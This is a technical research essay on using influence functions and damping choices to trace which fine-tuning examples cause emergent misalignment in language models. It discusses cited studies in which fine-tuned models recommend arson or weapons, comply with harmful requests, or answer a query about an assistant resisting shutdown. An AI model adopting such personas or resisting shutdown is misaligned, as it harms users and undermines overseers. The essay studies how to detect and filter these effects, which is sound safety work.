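Wang and colleagues show that stopping an iterative solver after J steps of size α has roughly the same effect as increasing the damping λ by 1/(αJ). With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the increase is 0.1, so setting λ to 0.001 gives scores close to those for λ = 0.101. In the example above, Y would score about 1.8 instead of 18.2.

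Stopping training after a finite number of steps limits an example's influence much as damping does, at least for plain gradient descent with constant curvature. In a very flat direction, there is little curvature to counteract an example's gradient, so the example's effect keeps growing for as long as training continues. A run of T steps with learning rate η limits that growth about as much as damping of 1/(ηT) would. This suggests choosing λ based on the length of the run. Wang and colleagues did something similar in their main comparisons, using the damping implied by SOURCE, the method that splits a training run into segments. The argument is appealing for fine-tuning, where runs are short. However, language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so 1/(ηT) can't be carried over directly.

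### The rules that researchers use

Grosse and colleagues set the damping term λ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue. Kowal and colleagues, who studied emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, used 0.001 in every layer.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, set λ to match the weight decay used in training. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights that adds the same constant to the curvature in every direction. Using that constant as λ makes the Hessian describe the loss that training minimized. λ was 0.00001 for a small regression network and 0.001 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Under this rule, a fine-tuning run without weight decay would get no damping.

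They then handled the remaining flat directions with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the eigenvalues above a cutoff and sets the contribution of all other directions to zero. Their cutoff was 0.0001 times the largest eigenvalue in the layer. They needed a cutoff above zero because numerical error may turn an eigenvalue that should be exactly zero into a tiny positive number, whose inverse would outweigh everything else.

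Hong and colleagues also used a pseudo-inverse, with a fixed cutoff of 0.0001 and no damping. They were comparing several approximations of the curvature and thought damping would distort the differences between them.

The table applies each rule to the two-direction example, treating it as a single layer.

| Rule | λ in the example | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the mean eigenvalue (Grosse and colleagues) | 0.0505 | 0.95 | 3.3 |
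| Fixed at 0.001 (Kowal and colleagues) | 0.001 | 1.00 | 18.2 |
| Weight decay of 0.00001, then a relative cutoff (Mlodozeniec and colleagues) | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| No damping, fixed cutoff (Hong and colleagues) | 0 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

Y ranks first under all four rules, but its lead over X ranges from about 3.5-fold to 20-fold. If there were a third example that pushed a little along both directions, the rankings could easily differ between rules.

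### Dropping flat directions instead of damping them

Damping gradually reduces the contribution of flat directions, while a pseudo-inverse removes any direction whose curvature is below a cutoff and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the layer in the example had a third direction, with eigenvalue 200, in which the gradients of the query and the two training examples have no component. The relative cutoff would rise to 0.02, the flat direction would fall below it, and Y's score would drop from 20 to zero even though Y had not changed.

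Damping and the cutoff also interact. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add the damping before they apply the cutoff, so every eigenvalue is at least λ. With a weight decay of 0.001, the cutoff removes nothing unless the layer's largest eigenvalue is above about 10. With a weight decay of 0.00001, that threshold falls to about 0.1.

They also have a theoretical reason for using a pseudo-inverse, which comes from differentiating through every step of a training run whose learning rate shrinks over time. They prove that if the run settles into a local minimum, and some further conditions hold, the result approaches the influence formula with a pseudo-inverse, plus a term that lies in directions with exactly zero curvature and depends on the path that training took. They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the two methods' predictions had a correlation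 of about 0.9. The gradient of the measurement had almost no component in the zero-curvature directions, so ignoring them made little difference for that network.

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that leaving out flat directions made scores worse at predicting retraining, because the directions whose removal they compared had low but nonzero curvature, with eigenvalues between 0.00001 and 0.1. They set λ to just 0.0001 in this experiment because heavier damping would have hidden the effect.

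Ideally, we would keep directions that have slight but real curvature and drop those that look curved only because of rounding or too little data. Neither a single cutoff nor a single λ can reliably separate the two.

### Why 0.001 means different things in different models

λ has the same units as the eigenvalues, so a value like 0.001 is neither large nor small until one knows what it is being added to.

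The scale of the loss is one reason. Multiplying the training loss by a constant c multiplies both the training gradients and the curvature by c. Each term of the score becomes

q · ct / (cσ + λ) = q · t / (σ + λ/c)

so the effect is the same as dividing λ by c. Grosse and colleagues sum the loss over the tokens of a text, while much training code averages it. If every answer has 300 tokens, switching from the sum to the average makes c equal to 1/300, and a λ of 0.001 then acts like 0.3. In the two-direction example, that is enough to put X first.

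The effect can be even larger because EK-FAC estimates its eigenvalues from squared gradients. If the code also averages the loss when estimating them, the eigenvalues shrink by a factor of 300², or 90,000, and λ = 0.001 acts like λ = 90. The scores in the example are then practically gradient dot products, even though λ is still small in the settings file.

A fixed λ also changes how much each layer counts in the total, because the scale of the eigenvalues differs between layers. If the eigenvalues are around 1 in one layer and around 0.0001 in another, adding 0.001 reduces the first layer's contributions by about 0.1% and divides the second's by about 11. Setting λ to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue would reduce both by about 9%.

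It's hard to know how much this matters in practice, but one check by Kowal and colleagues gives a hint. To save computing time, they calculated influence from only some of the layers. Even with only every fifth or sixth layer, the scores usually correlated above 0.9 with those from all layers, but for the medical advice and mathematics datasets the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. If different layers rank the examples similarly, changing how much each layer counts should have little effect on the overall ranking. The layers seem to differ more on those two datasets, so a fixed λ and a layer-by-layer λ could give noticeably different rankings.

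With LoRA adapters, a fixed λ can produce different rankings for two models that behave identically. An adapter has two thin matrices, B and A. Multiplying every number in B by 10 and dividing every number in A by 10 leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But it makes the gradients for A ten times as large and the curvature 100 times as large, while the gradients and curvature for B shrink by the same factors. A fixed λ of 0.001 then acts like 0.00001 on A and like 0.1 on B. This matters in practice because training usually starts with B at zero. After a short run, B is often still small, which makes the curvature for A small too, so a fixed λ can nearly erase A's part of the score.

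Setting λ from the mean eigenvalue of each matrix avoids all of these problems, since λ rises and falls with the curvature. But the mean can be very different from the curvature in a typical direction. If a layer has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.01, the mean is about 1. Setting λ to a tenth of the mean makes it about 0.1, which is ten times the curvature in almost every direction. The curvature of trained networks tends to be lopsided in this way, so a tenth of the mean may be much heavier damping than it sounds.

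None of these rules makes the size of the scores reliable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that approximations like K-FAC can predict the order of effects well but still be wrong about their size by a large factor. They correct for this by multiplying all the scores by one number, which they get by checking the approximate inverse Hessian against exact products of the Hessian with training gradients. This correction requires no retraining and doesn't change the ranking.

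### What experiments show so far

The most thoroughly tested value of λ is infinity, which gives the gradient dot product. Grosse and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues both found that it did worse than scores that use curvature. Using some curvature therefore seems to help, but these results still leave a very wide range of possible values for λ.

There is much less evidence about the effect of damping within that range. Sindlinger and colleagues tried two values and found sentences with the right grammatical pattern about equally often with each. That is mildly reassuring, but this measure is coarse, and two rankings could score equally well on it and still differ on which sentences matter most.

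Wang and colleagues' results on flat directions favor light damping, at least for small image classifiers, but their experiments removed directions and did not vary λ itself. Hong and colleagues say they don't know how sensitive their results are to either damping or the cutoff.

For emergent misalignment, Kowal and colleagues report results only for λ = 0.001. Their rankings worked, since retraining without the top-ranked examples made the models less misaligned. Another value might have worked better, or almost any value might have been good enough.

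### Is a change of persona steep or flat?

The best λ for a misaligned model probably depends on where the persona shift lies. If it lies mostly in steep directions, a small λ could let flat directions unrelated to misalignment outweigh it, much as Y overtook X. A large λ would suppress the shift if it lies mostly in flat directions. None of the experiments above measured where the shift lies, so this is conjecture.

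There is a decent argument that the parameter directions for a persona have high curvature. If a persona affects a whole answer, as a topic does, the gradients of the separate tokens add up along those directions.

The harmful directions may be flat because a direction counts as steep only if moving along it changes the model's predictions on the data used to measure curvature. Researchers often use the fine-tuning data for this, as Kowal and colleagues did with up to 5,000 examples. For the career model, that would mean career questions only. Moving the weights in some directions might change what the model says about burning oil while hardly affecting its career advice. Those directions would look flat on the career data, however harmful they were.

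Both could be true of the same model. The part of the persona that shows up in career answers would be steep, and the part that shows up only elsewhere would be flat. The ranking would then depend on the data used to measure curvature as well as on λ. Adding ordinary chat to that data would make the second part look steeper, because changes to that part would affect chat responses but not career answers. Epifano's rank-1 adapter shows that changing very few directions can produce misalignment, but not how steep those directions are.

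Two calculations that require no retraining would together show whether the choice of damping λ is likely to matter, though not which λ is best. The first rotates the gradient of the measurement, such as the log-probability of misaligned answers, into EK-FAC's directions and adds up its squared entries in bands of curvature, from steepest to flattest. The second does the same for the total change in the weights during fine-tuning, which would show how much the weights moved in each band.

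### A sweep that would settle it

For their own setting, Hong and colleagues propose varying λ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹ and the cutoff from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², both in even steps on a logarithmic scale, and calculating the linear datamodeling score for each combination. They would also run damping with no cutoff, and a very small cutoff with no damping, to separate numerical problems from real differences in accuracy.

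For the career model, it would make more sense to express λ as a multiple of each matrix's mean eigenvalue, say from 0.0001 to 10 in tenfold steps, with the gradient dot product as a seventh setting. The extra rankings take little computation because the eigenvectors and eigenvalues stay the same. We only need to redo the division for the query gradient, and a single pass over the training examples can serve all seven settings.

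The rankings may be nearly identical. If the same examples fill most of the top tenth (590 of the 5,900) at every setting, λ doesn't matter much for filtering, and the sweep can stop there.

If the rankings differ, one has to retrain models to choose between them. A filter-and-retrain test needs new models for every setting, because each ranking removes different examples. With twelve models per setting, as Paulo and colleagues trained, and twelve more for random removal, that comes to 96 runs. The linear datamodeling score takes more runs at the start, perhaps 500 for 100 subsets with five models each. But those subsets are random and don't depend on λ, so the same 500 models can be used to test any number of damping values, cutoffs and choices of curvature data. One should pick the best setting on half of the subsets and report its score on the other half, since picking from many settings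 and scoring the winner on the same noisy runs would inflate its score.

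## What changes when the target is a persona and not a single fact?

The influence formula accepts any differentiable measurement, so in principle it works for a persona as well as for a fact, such as the capital of France. A fact has a short answer, and we can check a ranking against the limited set of documents that state it. A persona is harder to measure and check because no single answer defines it and the documents that produce it may never mention it.

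### Recovering a single fact

Memorized text is the easiest case. Grosse and colleagues had their models complete six famous passages, and each time the highest-ranked training texts contained the passage itself.

Facts are harder, because many differently worded sentences can state or hint at them. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test on facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mention both entities of a test fact. For rarer entities, they also removed sentences that mention only one. They kept the 261 facts that only the first model had learned, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Then they ranked a sample of about five million sentences for each fact.

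At most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities, and the figure was 35% for a model trained on a different corpus. These rates are far above chance, but most of the top sentences did not state the fact. For the grammatical patterns in the same study, the best rates ranged from 86% for phrases like "there are few cars" to 30% for reflexive pronouns. A plain keyword search found the reflexives 100% of the time.

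With K-FAC, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two entities. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues say these fragments ranked highly because the team scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

A high score for a sentence that mentions only Paris may be correct. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, treats a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that sentence. Giving more weight to a sentence about Paris may well make "Paris" a more probable answer, but the sentence won't show where the model learned the fact.

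Influence scores also depend on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff," and scored the influence of various training sentences on it. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its score as long as the president's name came last. When the name came first, the score dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference.

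Sindlinger and colleagues' test requires a property that specific examples carry, so that one can remove those examples and check whether the scores find them. The career model has no such property, because its persona may come from the combined effect of all its training answers.

### One answer is a poor query

Suppose the fine-tuned model recommends arson in reply to a question about a noisy neighbor. The gradient of that answer's log-probability has a part that makes the model more malicious, but it also has parts that make the model more likely to discuss neighbors, use short sentences and write numbered lists. A training example can get a high influence score by matching any of these parts.

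Averaging over many answers reduces the problem. Say each query gradient has a shared part of length 1, which belongs to the persona, and an unrelated part of length 3. If the unrelated parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other, averaging n of them shrinks their combined length to 3/√n, while the shared part stays at 1. The cosine between the average and the shared part, which is 1 when they point the same way, is then

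1 / √(1 + 9/n)

| Number of answers averaged | Cosine with the shared part |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

Influence is linear in the query gradient, so averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the separate scores.

The answers need to come from different questions. Suppose half of the squared length of the unrelated part comes from the question's topic and half from the answer's wording. Averaging ten answers then gives a cosine of 0.73 if each answers a different question, but 0.41 if they all answer the same one, because averaging doesn't remove the topic they share.

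Averaging can't remove what all the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. Paulo and colleagues dealt with this by using good answers as well as bad ones. For each of their 44 questions, they took the judge's scores for ten answers, subtracted the question's mean, and used the results to weight the gradients. Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 7 and 7. The mean is 4, so the bad answers get weights of +3 and the good ones −3 (the sign is flipped so that misalignment counts as positive). These weights sum to zero, so anything all four gradients share cancels out, leaving the differences between the bad answers and the good ones. Those should be mostly misalignment, but they could include length if bad answers tend to be shorter.

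Some evidence suggests that these queries capture something shared. Paulo and colleagues built a query from half of the questions and tested the retrained models on all of them, and it worked as well as the full query. Queries built from one type of question, such as safety questions, also transferred reasonably well to other types. Kowal and colleagues averaged gradients over the answers that a judge rated worst and found little difference between using one answer and using five, which is surprising given the table above. Perhaps the shared part is larger than I assumed there, or their tests were too coarse to show the difference.

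Even a query built from the contrast between bad and good answers can contain a lot of unrelated material. Nadaf measured the difference in log-probability between misaligned and aligned answers to the same questions, then calculated how far the first step of fine-tuning on various datasets would push this difference toward the misaligned answers. The cosine with the gradient of this difference was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for harmless chat, and 0.032 for insecure code with scrambled prompts, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. So nearly any real text pushed the measurement in the "misaligned" direction. To see an effect of intent, he had to compare identical code with and without a framing that made it educational, and the difference was about 7% of the push that both versions shared.

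This matters less when all the training examples look alike, as in the career data. In a mixed dataset, harmless chat could outrank harmful code because of its format.

### Using a concept direction as the measurement

Kowal and colleagues replace the log-probability of an answer with the activation of a concept direction, and call the result Concept Influence. Let a(x, θ) be the activations at some layer when the model reads text x, and let v be the direction that tracks the trait. The measurement is

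f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Write J for the matrix of derivatives of those activations with respect to the weights. Since v is fixed, the query gradient is Jᵀv, and the influence of training example z is

−(Jᵀv)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The rest of the calculation, including EK-FAC and damping, stays the same.

For the weights up to that layer, the ordinary query gradient has nearly the same form, Jᵀu, where u is the change in activations that would most increase the log-probability of the answer. While v is the same for every text, u depends on every word of the answer, including the incidental ones. The text still affects the score through J, so averaging over several texts can help.

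Kowal and colleagues asked a version of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on a mix of neutral and extreme opinions, how to get revenge on someone who hurt you deeply. It recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. To see what the influential training examples had in common, they grouped them by the features of a sparse autoencoder. The top groups under ordinary influence scores were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while those under Concept Influence were about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Nearly all of the influence of the Concept Influence groups came from the extreme opinions. Kowal and colleagues attribute the ordinary result to "distractor" words in the answer.

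This is one answer from one model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top Concept Influence group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top ordinary group. I don't think that ratio is meaningful, because the first score is in units of activation and the second in units of log-probability.

The choice of measurement changes the rankings a lot. On three of the four datasets, Concept Influence and ordinary influence scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45. In retraining tests, filtering by Concept Influence changed the trait more than filtering by ordinary influence scores did.

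A score based on a concept direction leaves out all weights after the chosen layer, because they can't affect that layer's activations. Kowal and colleagues used layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 16 of 32 in Llama, so for Llama they ignored about half of the network.

A single direction may also capture only part of a persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that produce misaligned answers when added to a model's activations. In Gemma 2, the three strongest directions led to different kinds of bad answers: dreams of world domination, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization. The directions that fine-tuning had strengthened most were not the most effective, so someone who picks v because it grew during fine-tuning could easily pick a direction that has little effect.

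The same study gives a reason not to judge a ranking by how sinister its top examples look. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful directions. The top documents were full of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on them didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. The ranking used activations without training gradients, so the result doesn't test Concept Influence, but it does show that a document can be about a persona without teaching it. The sensible-looking groups in the revenge example are therefore weak evidence.

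### Influence spread over many examples

If 6,000 training examples contribute equally to a persona, removing any 600 of them removes a tenth of the linear effect, so no ranking could do better than random removal. A ranking is useful only to the extent that some examples contribute more than others.

Grosse and colleagues scored over five million pretraining texts with their largest model and fitted a power law to the 500 highest scores for each query. The exponent was 2.1 for a query about making paperclips, 2.28 for one about an assistant resisting shutdown, and 2.57 for one about water. A power law with an exponent below 3 has infinite variance, so rare texts with very high scores matter a great deal. With these exponents, doubling the score reduces the number of texts above it by a factor of only two to three.

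Grosse and colleagues found that, for each query they tested on a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence. They call this a crude measure because it ignores negative scores.

Still, no single text dominated. An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. No text scored that high for any of the eight plotted queries, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Training raises the probability of a long answer by far more than a factor of 2.7, so each answer must depend on many texts.

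The exponents indicate heavier tails for the two role-playing queries than for the one about water, which suggests that influence on the role-playing queries was concentrated in fewer texts. Three queries can't settle this, but they give no reason to assume that influence on a persona is always spread over more texts than influence on a simple fact.

The role-playing results are the closest thing this 2023 work has to a study of personas. For the shutdown query, the top texts in the 52-billion-parameter model were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things. The highest-ranked text was a scene in which the computer Hal seems reluctant to part with its crew. Another was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For the paperclip query and one about becoming superintelligent, nearly all the top texts were articles on the dangers of advanced AI. In the smallest model,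 a top text for the paperclip query was just the word "paper" repeated.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating characters and descriptions from their training data at an abstract level. They saw no sign of sophisticated planning behind the behavior but acknowledged that influence functions might miss it. If planning ability comes from a great many examples, no single one will rank high, and the same could be true of a persona.

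These findings also concern pretraining, whereas for emergent misalignment we want to know what fine-tuning added. The answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues computed the influence scores on smaller, pretrained models. The scores therefore help explain why the model could give such answers, but not why the assistant gave them.

In Paulo and colleagues' career data, influence on misalignment was spread over the whole dataset, but very unevenly. They sorted the examples by influence, split them into ten equal groups, and trained a model on each group alone. The model trained on the top group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a model trained on a random tenth of the data, and the model trained on the bottom group had a rate about 20 points below it. The rate fell fairly steadily from the top group to the bottom, although not at every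 step.

Adding up the scores would still be a poor way to predict the effect of deleting examples. Removing a random fifth of the bad data barely changed the misalignment rate from 45%, though a rate proportional to the amount of bad data would have fallen to 36%. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Yet when Paulo and colleagues trained a model on the least influential fifth alone, it still became misaligned, so those examples don't counteract misalignment by themselves. Training on a random 5% of the data was enough to match the full rate. Beyond that amount, which examples dominate the mix seems to matter more than how many there are.

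### When log-probability and behavior come apart

Ordinary influence scores estimate changes in log-probability, but people care about how often the model misbehaves. Suppose the model gives either a good or a bad answer, and let m be the log of the odds of a bad one. Raising m from −10 to −7 takes the rate of bad answers from 0.005% to 0.09%. In a test with 440 answers, we would probably see no bad answers either way. Raising m from −1 to 1 is a smaller change, but it takes the rate from 27% to 73%.

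This doesn't affect the ranking when there is only one question, because examples that raise m more also raise the rate more. With many questions it can, because an average of log-probabilities weights every question equally, while the misalignment rate changes mostly on questions where the model might plausibly give either an aligned or a misaligned answer.

Nadaf's experiments show how large the gap can be between the log-probability a model gives to misaligned answers and how often it writes them. He fine-tuned one model on bad advice and insecure code from four domains and another on the same amount of harmless data. When the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data. But the average log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers rose by 128 with the bad data and by 115 with the harmless data, so most of the rise had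 nothing to do with misalignment.

In another experiment, he tested whether a gradient calculation at the start of fine-tuning could predict later changes in his measurement, the gap in log-probability between misaligned and aligned answers. It predicted them quite well, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 across questions after as many as 375 steps, but it mostly identified questions that would shift under any fine-tuning. The judged answers didn't follow the expected pattern. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

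Paulo and colleagues' weighted query is a partial solution. A single score from the judge has no gradient, but the average score over sampled answers does. That gradient equals the average of each answer's score times the gradient of its log-probability, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Weighting sampled answers by their centered scores approximates this gradient, so the query tracks what the model tends to produce. But it is only a slope at the current weights, so it can't predict the effect of a large change to the data.

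In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raised the broader objection that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which need not correspond to changes in behavior. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful examples, harmless examples, or a mix, and tested how often each model complied with harmful requests. The harmless data left compliance below 1% and the other two datasets raised it to about 90%, but the weights moved a similar distance in all three cases (0.11 to 0.13).

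I don't think this result shows what the paper claims. An influence score depends on the direction in which the weights move, and two moves of equal length can have completely different effects. Judging by the reported distances, that seems to have happened here. The harmful and harmless models were 0.18 apart, about what we would expect if each had moved 0.13 in perpendicular directions. But the harmful and mixed models were 0.16 apart even though they behaved alike. Much of the movement therefore seems not to have affected compliance, and a useful score has to isolate the movement that did.

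Li and colleagues also argued that damping makes the Hessian irrelevant for LoRA adapters. They reasoned that such a Hessian has few nonzero eigenvalues, so its damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ. That follows only if the nonzero eigenvalues are small compared with λ. For an eigenvalue of 1 and a λ of 0.1, the damped inverse is 0.91, while their approximation gives 10.

Their experimental results are harder to dismiss. They mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was harmful. On Llama, the gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92% of the time with 20 harmless examples, but at most 7.3% of the time with 230. Simply comparing activations did so 97.7% of the time. For an answer about insider trading, one method's top example was about recycling paper. Training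 on harmless examples alone did not produce the behavior, so the harmful ones clearly caused it, and the methods that missed them really did fail.

The experiment's results may have been worse because it used one answer per query, which lets wording and format dominate, and did not test EK-FAC. Since then, Kowal and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues have filtered data by influence, retrained, and seen behavior change in the predicted direction. These findings contradict the claim that scores based on weights can't track behavior, but they only partly address the result with 20 harmful examples out of 250, because most of the later tests used data that was half bad or entirely bad. The exception is Kowal and colleagues' test on a real dataset of conversations, about 2% to 3% of it toxic, where filtering by attribution scores gave a somewhat better balance between safety and capability.

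### Persona directions in activations and in weights

Nadaf's July 2026 experiments raise a further question about scores that rely on weight gradients. Removing his persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning had prevented misalignment. He also removed the same directions from the weight gradients, so that the matrices feeding each layer's output back into the network could not learn to write along them. This had no effect, with a misalignment rate of 26.6%, compared with 26.7% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrices.

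The two experiments aren't perfectly matched. Nadaf trained seven types of weight matrix in the first and only two in the second. The first also eliminated the narrow bad behavior in the training data, while the second largely preserved it. But each experiment had its own control, and their results differ sharply.

Training could still strengthen a persona after its direction is removed from the weight gradients. Suppose the persona activation is w₂ · w₁ · x, where x is the input and w₁ and w₂ are weights in an earlier and a later layer. Removing the direction from the gradients prevents w₂ from changing, so the later layer can't learn to write more strongly along that direction. But training can still raise the activation by changing w₁, because the existing w₂ passes the change on. Removing the direction from the activations blocks both routes.

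The direct route seems to contribute something. When Nadaf kept only the part of the weight gradient along the persona directions, 11.5% of answers were misaligned.

Nadaf's result suggests that a search for the examples that strengthen a persona would miss most of what matters if it used only the part of each training gradient that writes directly along v. Concept Influence doesn't restrict the gradient this way, since Jᵀv includes every route by which the weights up to the chosen layer affect the activation. In the example above, it includes the slopes with respect to both w₁ and w₂. Nadaf notes that he never built this gradient, so his experiment doesn't show whether it would have blocked the persona.

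When he removed the persona directions from an already misaligned model, only while it was writing its answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. The persona needed those directions to form, at least in this one model, but much of the finished behavior didn't depend on them. A Concept Influence score based on those directions alone could therefore miss training examples that strengthen the rest of the behavior.

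He also measured curvature along the main directions in which three misaligned models' weights had moved, and found that the total was 6.9 times that of random directions. He did not run the same comparison for harmless fine-tuning, so this may be true of fine-tuning in general, not just of personas. If the result holds for the data used to fit EK-FAC, the persona shift lies in high-curvature directions, where light damping is riskier.

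## How much memory and computing time does it take?

Computing influence scores for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples takes a few hours on large GPUs. Checking the scores by retraining usually takes longer.

The work has four steps. The first is to fit the curvature factors, which are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues that EK-FAC uses to approximate the full Hessian. The second is to precondition the query by multiplying its gradient by the damped inverse of that approximation. The third is to compute the gradient of every training example and take its dot product with the preconditioned query. The fourth is to retrain the model on filtered data to test the ranking.

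The table gives rough estimates of the resources needed for the career model. One pass goes through all 5,900 career answers once, as the original fine-tuning run did.

| Step | Work for the career model |
|---|---|
| Fitting the curvature factors | Two passes, plus extra matrix arithmetic |
| Preconditioning the query | Gradients for 440 test answers, then a few matrix multiplications |
| Computing the training gradients | One pass |
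| Retraining to check | About 20 passes: twelve models without the top-ranked fifth of the data, twelve without a random fifth |

Grosse and colleagues point out that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which meant millions of dollars in 2023, and that a naive implementation would repeat this for every query. Most of their techniques are meant to avoid that cost. With 5,900 examples, by contrast, the training gradients take little computation, and the size of the curvature factors is often the harder problem.

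### Storing the curvature factors

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores an M by M matrix of eigenvectors, a P by P matrix of eigenvectors, and one eigenvalue for each weight. That makes

M² + P² + MP

numbers. The layer itself has MP weights, so the factors take up M/P + P/M + 1 times as much space as the weights. This ratio is 3 for a square matrix and rises as the matrix becomes more lopsided.

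Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models in which Kowal and colleagues traced emergent misalignment, has some matrices that are much larger in one dimension than the other. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), it has 28 layers, each with attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, gives the widths as 3,584 for the main activations, 18,944 inside the MLP, and 512 for the keys and values in the attention layers.

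| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Numbers stored | Compared with its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP gate and up (each) | 3,584 | 18,944 | 440 million | 6.5 times |
| MLP down | 18,944 | 3,584 | 440 million | 6.5 times |
| Attention query and output (each) | 3,584 | 3,584 | 39 million | 3 times |
| Attention key and value (each) | 3,584 | 512 | 15 million | 8.1 times |

Stored as 32-bit numbers, the factors for all 84 MLP matrices need about 148 GB, and those for the attention matrices need about 12 GB. The MLP factors and the model's 16-bit weights together slightly exceed the memory of two 80 GB GPUs.

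The gate and up matrices read the same input, so they can share one set of input eigenvectors. The query, key and value matrices can share another set for the same reason. Sharing saves only about 4 GB in total, because most of the space goes to the 18,944-wide side of the MLP. Each layer has three eigenvector matrices of that width, which take up 121 GB across all layers.

### Why a small adapter doesn't shrink them much

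A LoRA adapter has so few weights that one might expect it to solve the problem. A rank-64 adapter for the MLP down matrix has two matrices in sequence, the first with 18,944 inputs and 64 outputs and the second with 64 inputs and 3,584 outputs. Together they have 1.4 million weights, about 1/47 of the 68 million in the frozen matrix.

However, the first of these thin matrices receives all 18,944 activations, so its input covariance is as large as before. By the storage formula, it needs 18,944² + 64² + 18,944 × 64 numbers, or 360 million, which is nearly 300 times its own size. The other thin matrix adds 13 million. The adapter therefore needs 373 million numbers, only 15% fewer than the 440 million for the full matrix. The totals are the same for the gate and up matrices, but their large covariance is that of the output gradients.

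With rank-64 adapters on every MLP matrix, the factors still take up about 125 GB, and reducing the rank hardly shrinks them. At rank 1, the Kronecker approximation saves little memory. A rank-1 adapter on the down matrix has 22,528 weights, so its full Gauss-Newton Hessian has 508 million entries and fits in 2 GB, while EK-FAC would store 372 million numbers. For a model like Epifano's, with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, one could skip EK-FAC and invert the exact Hessian.

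For larger adapters, one has to compress the wide covariance or leave those matrices out.

### Where the time goes

Fitting the factors takes more computation than two ordinary passes over the data because the covariances must also be computed. For one MLP matrix with dimensions M and P, the forward and backward computation takes about 3MP multiplications per token, or 204 million. Adding that token to the two covariances takes another M² + P², or 372 million.

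After the first pass, the next step is to find the eigenvectors of each covariance matrix. The work grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so an 18,944-wide covariance takes nearly 150 times as long as a 3,584-wide one. The second pass then rotates each example's gradient into the new directions to re-estimate the eigenvalues. Rotating one M × P gradient table takes MP(M + P) multiplications, as much as the ordinary computation for about 7,500 tokens. For a 300-token answer, rotating each token's activations and gradients before multiplying them together gives the same result with about a twelfth of the work.

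Preconditioning a query requires one rotation into these directions and one back. That is about as much work as processing 15,000 tokens, or fifty 300-token answers, so this step takes very little compute once the factors exist.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared EK-FAC with conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that needs no fitting, on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million weights. Fitting EK-FAC took 1.17 hours, after which scoring 500 training examples for one query took 3.6 seconds. Conjugate gradient took 914 seconds per query. At these rates, EK-FAC takes less total time for five or more queries.

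For larger models, Kowal and colleagues timed how long several methods took to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to fit the factors.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Activation projection | 57 |

Activation projection takes the dot product of an example's activations with a concept direction. Projection difference compares this dot product for the training answer and the model's own answer, so the model has to write an answer to every training prompt. Neither method needs gradients or curvature. They also give different rankings, and their speed doesn't determine how accurate those rankings are.

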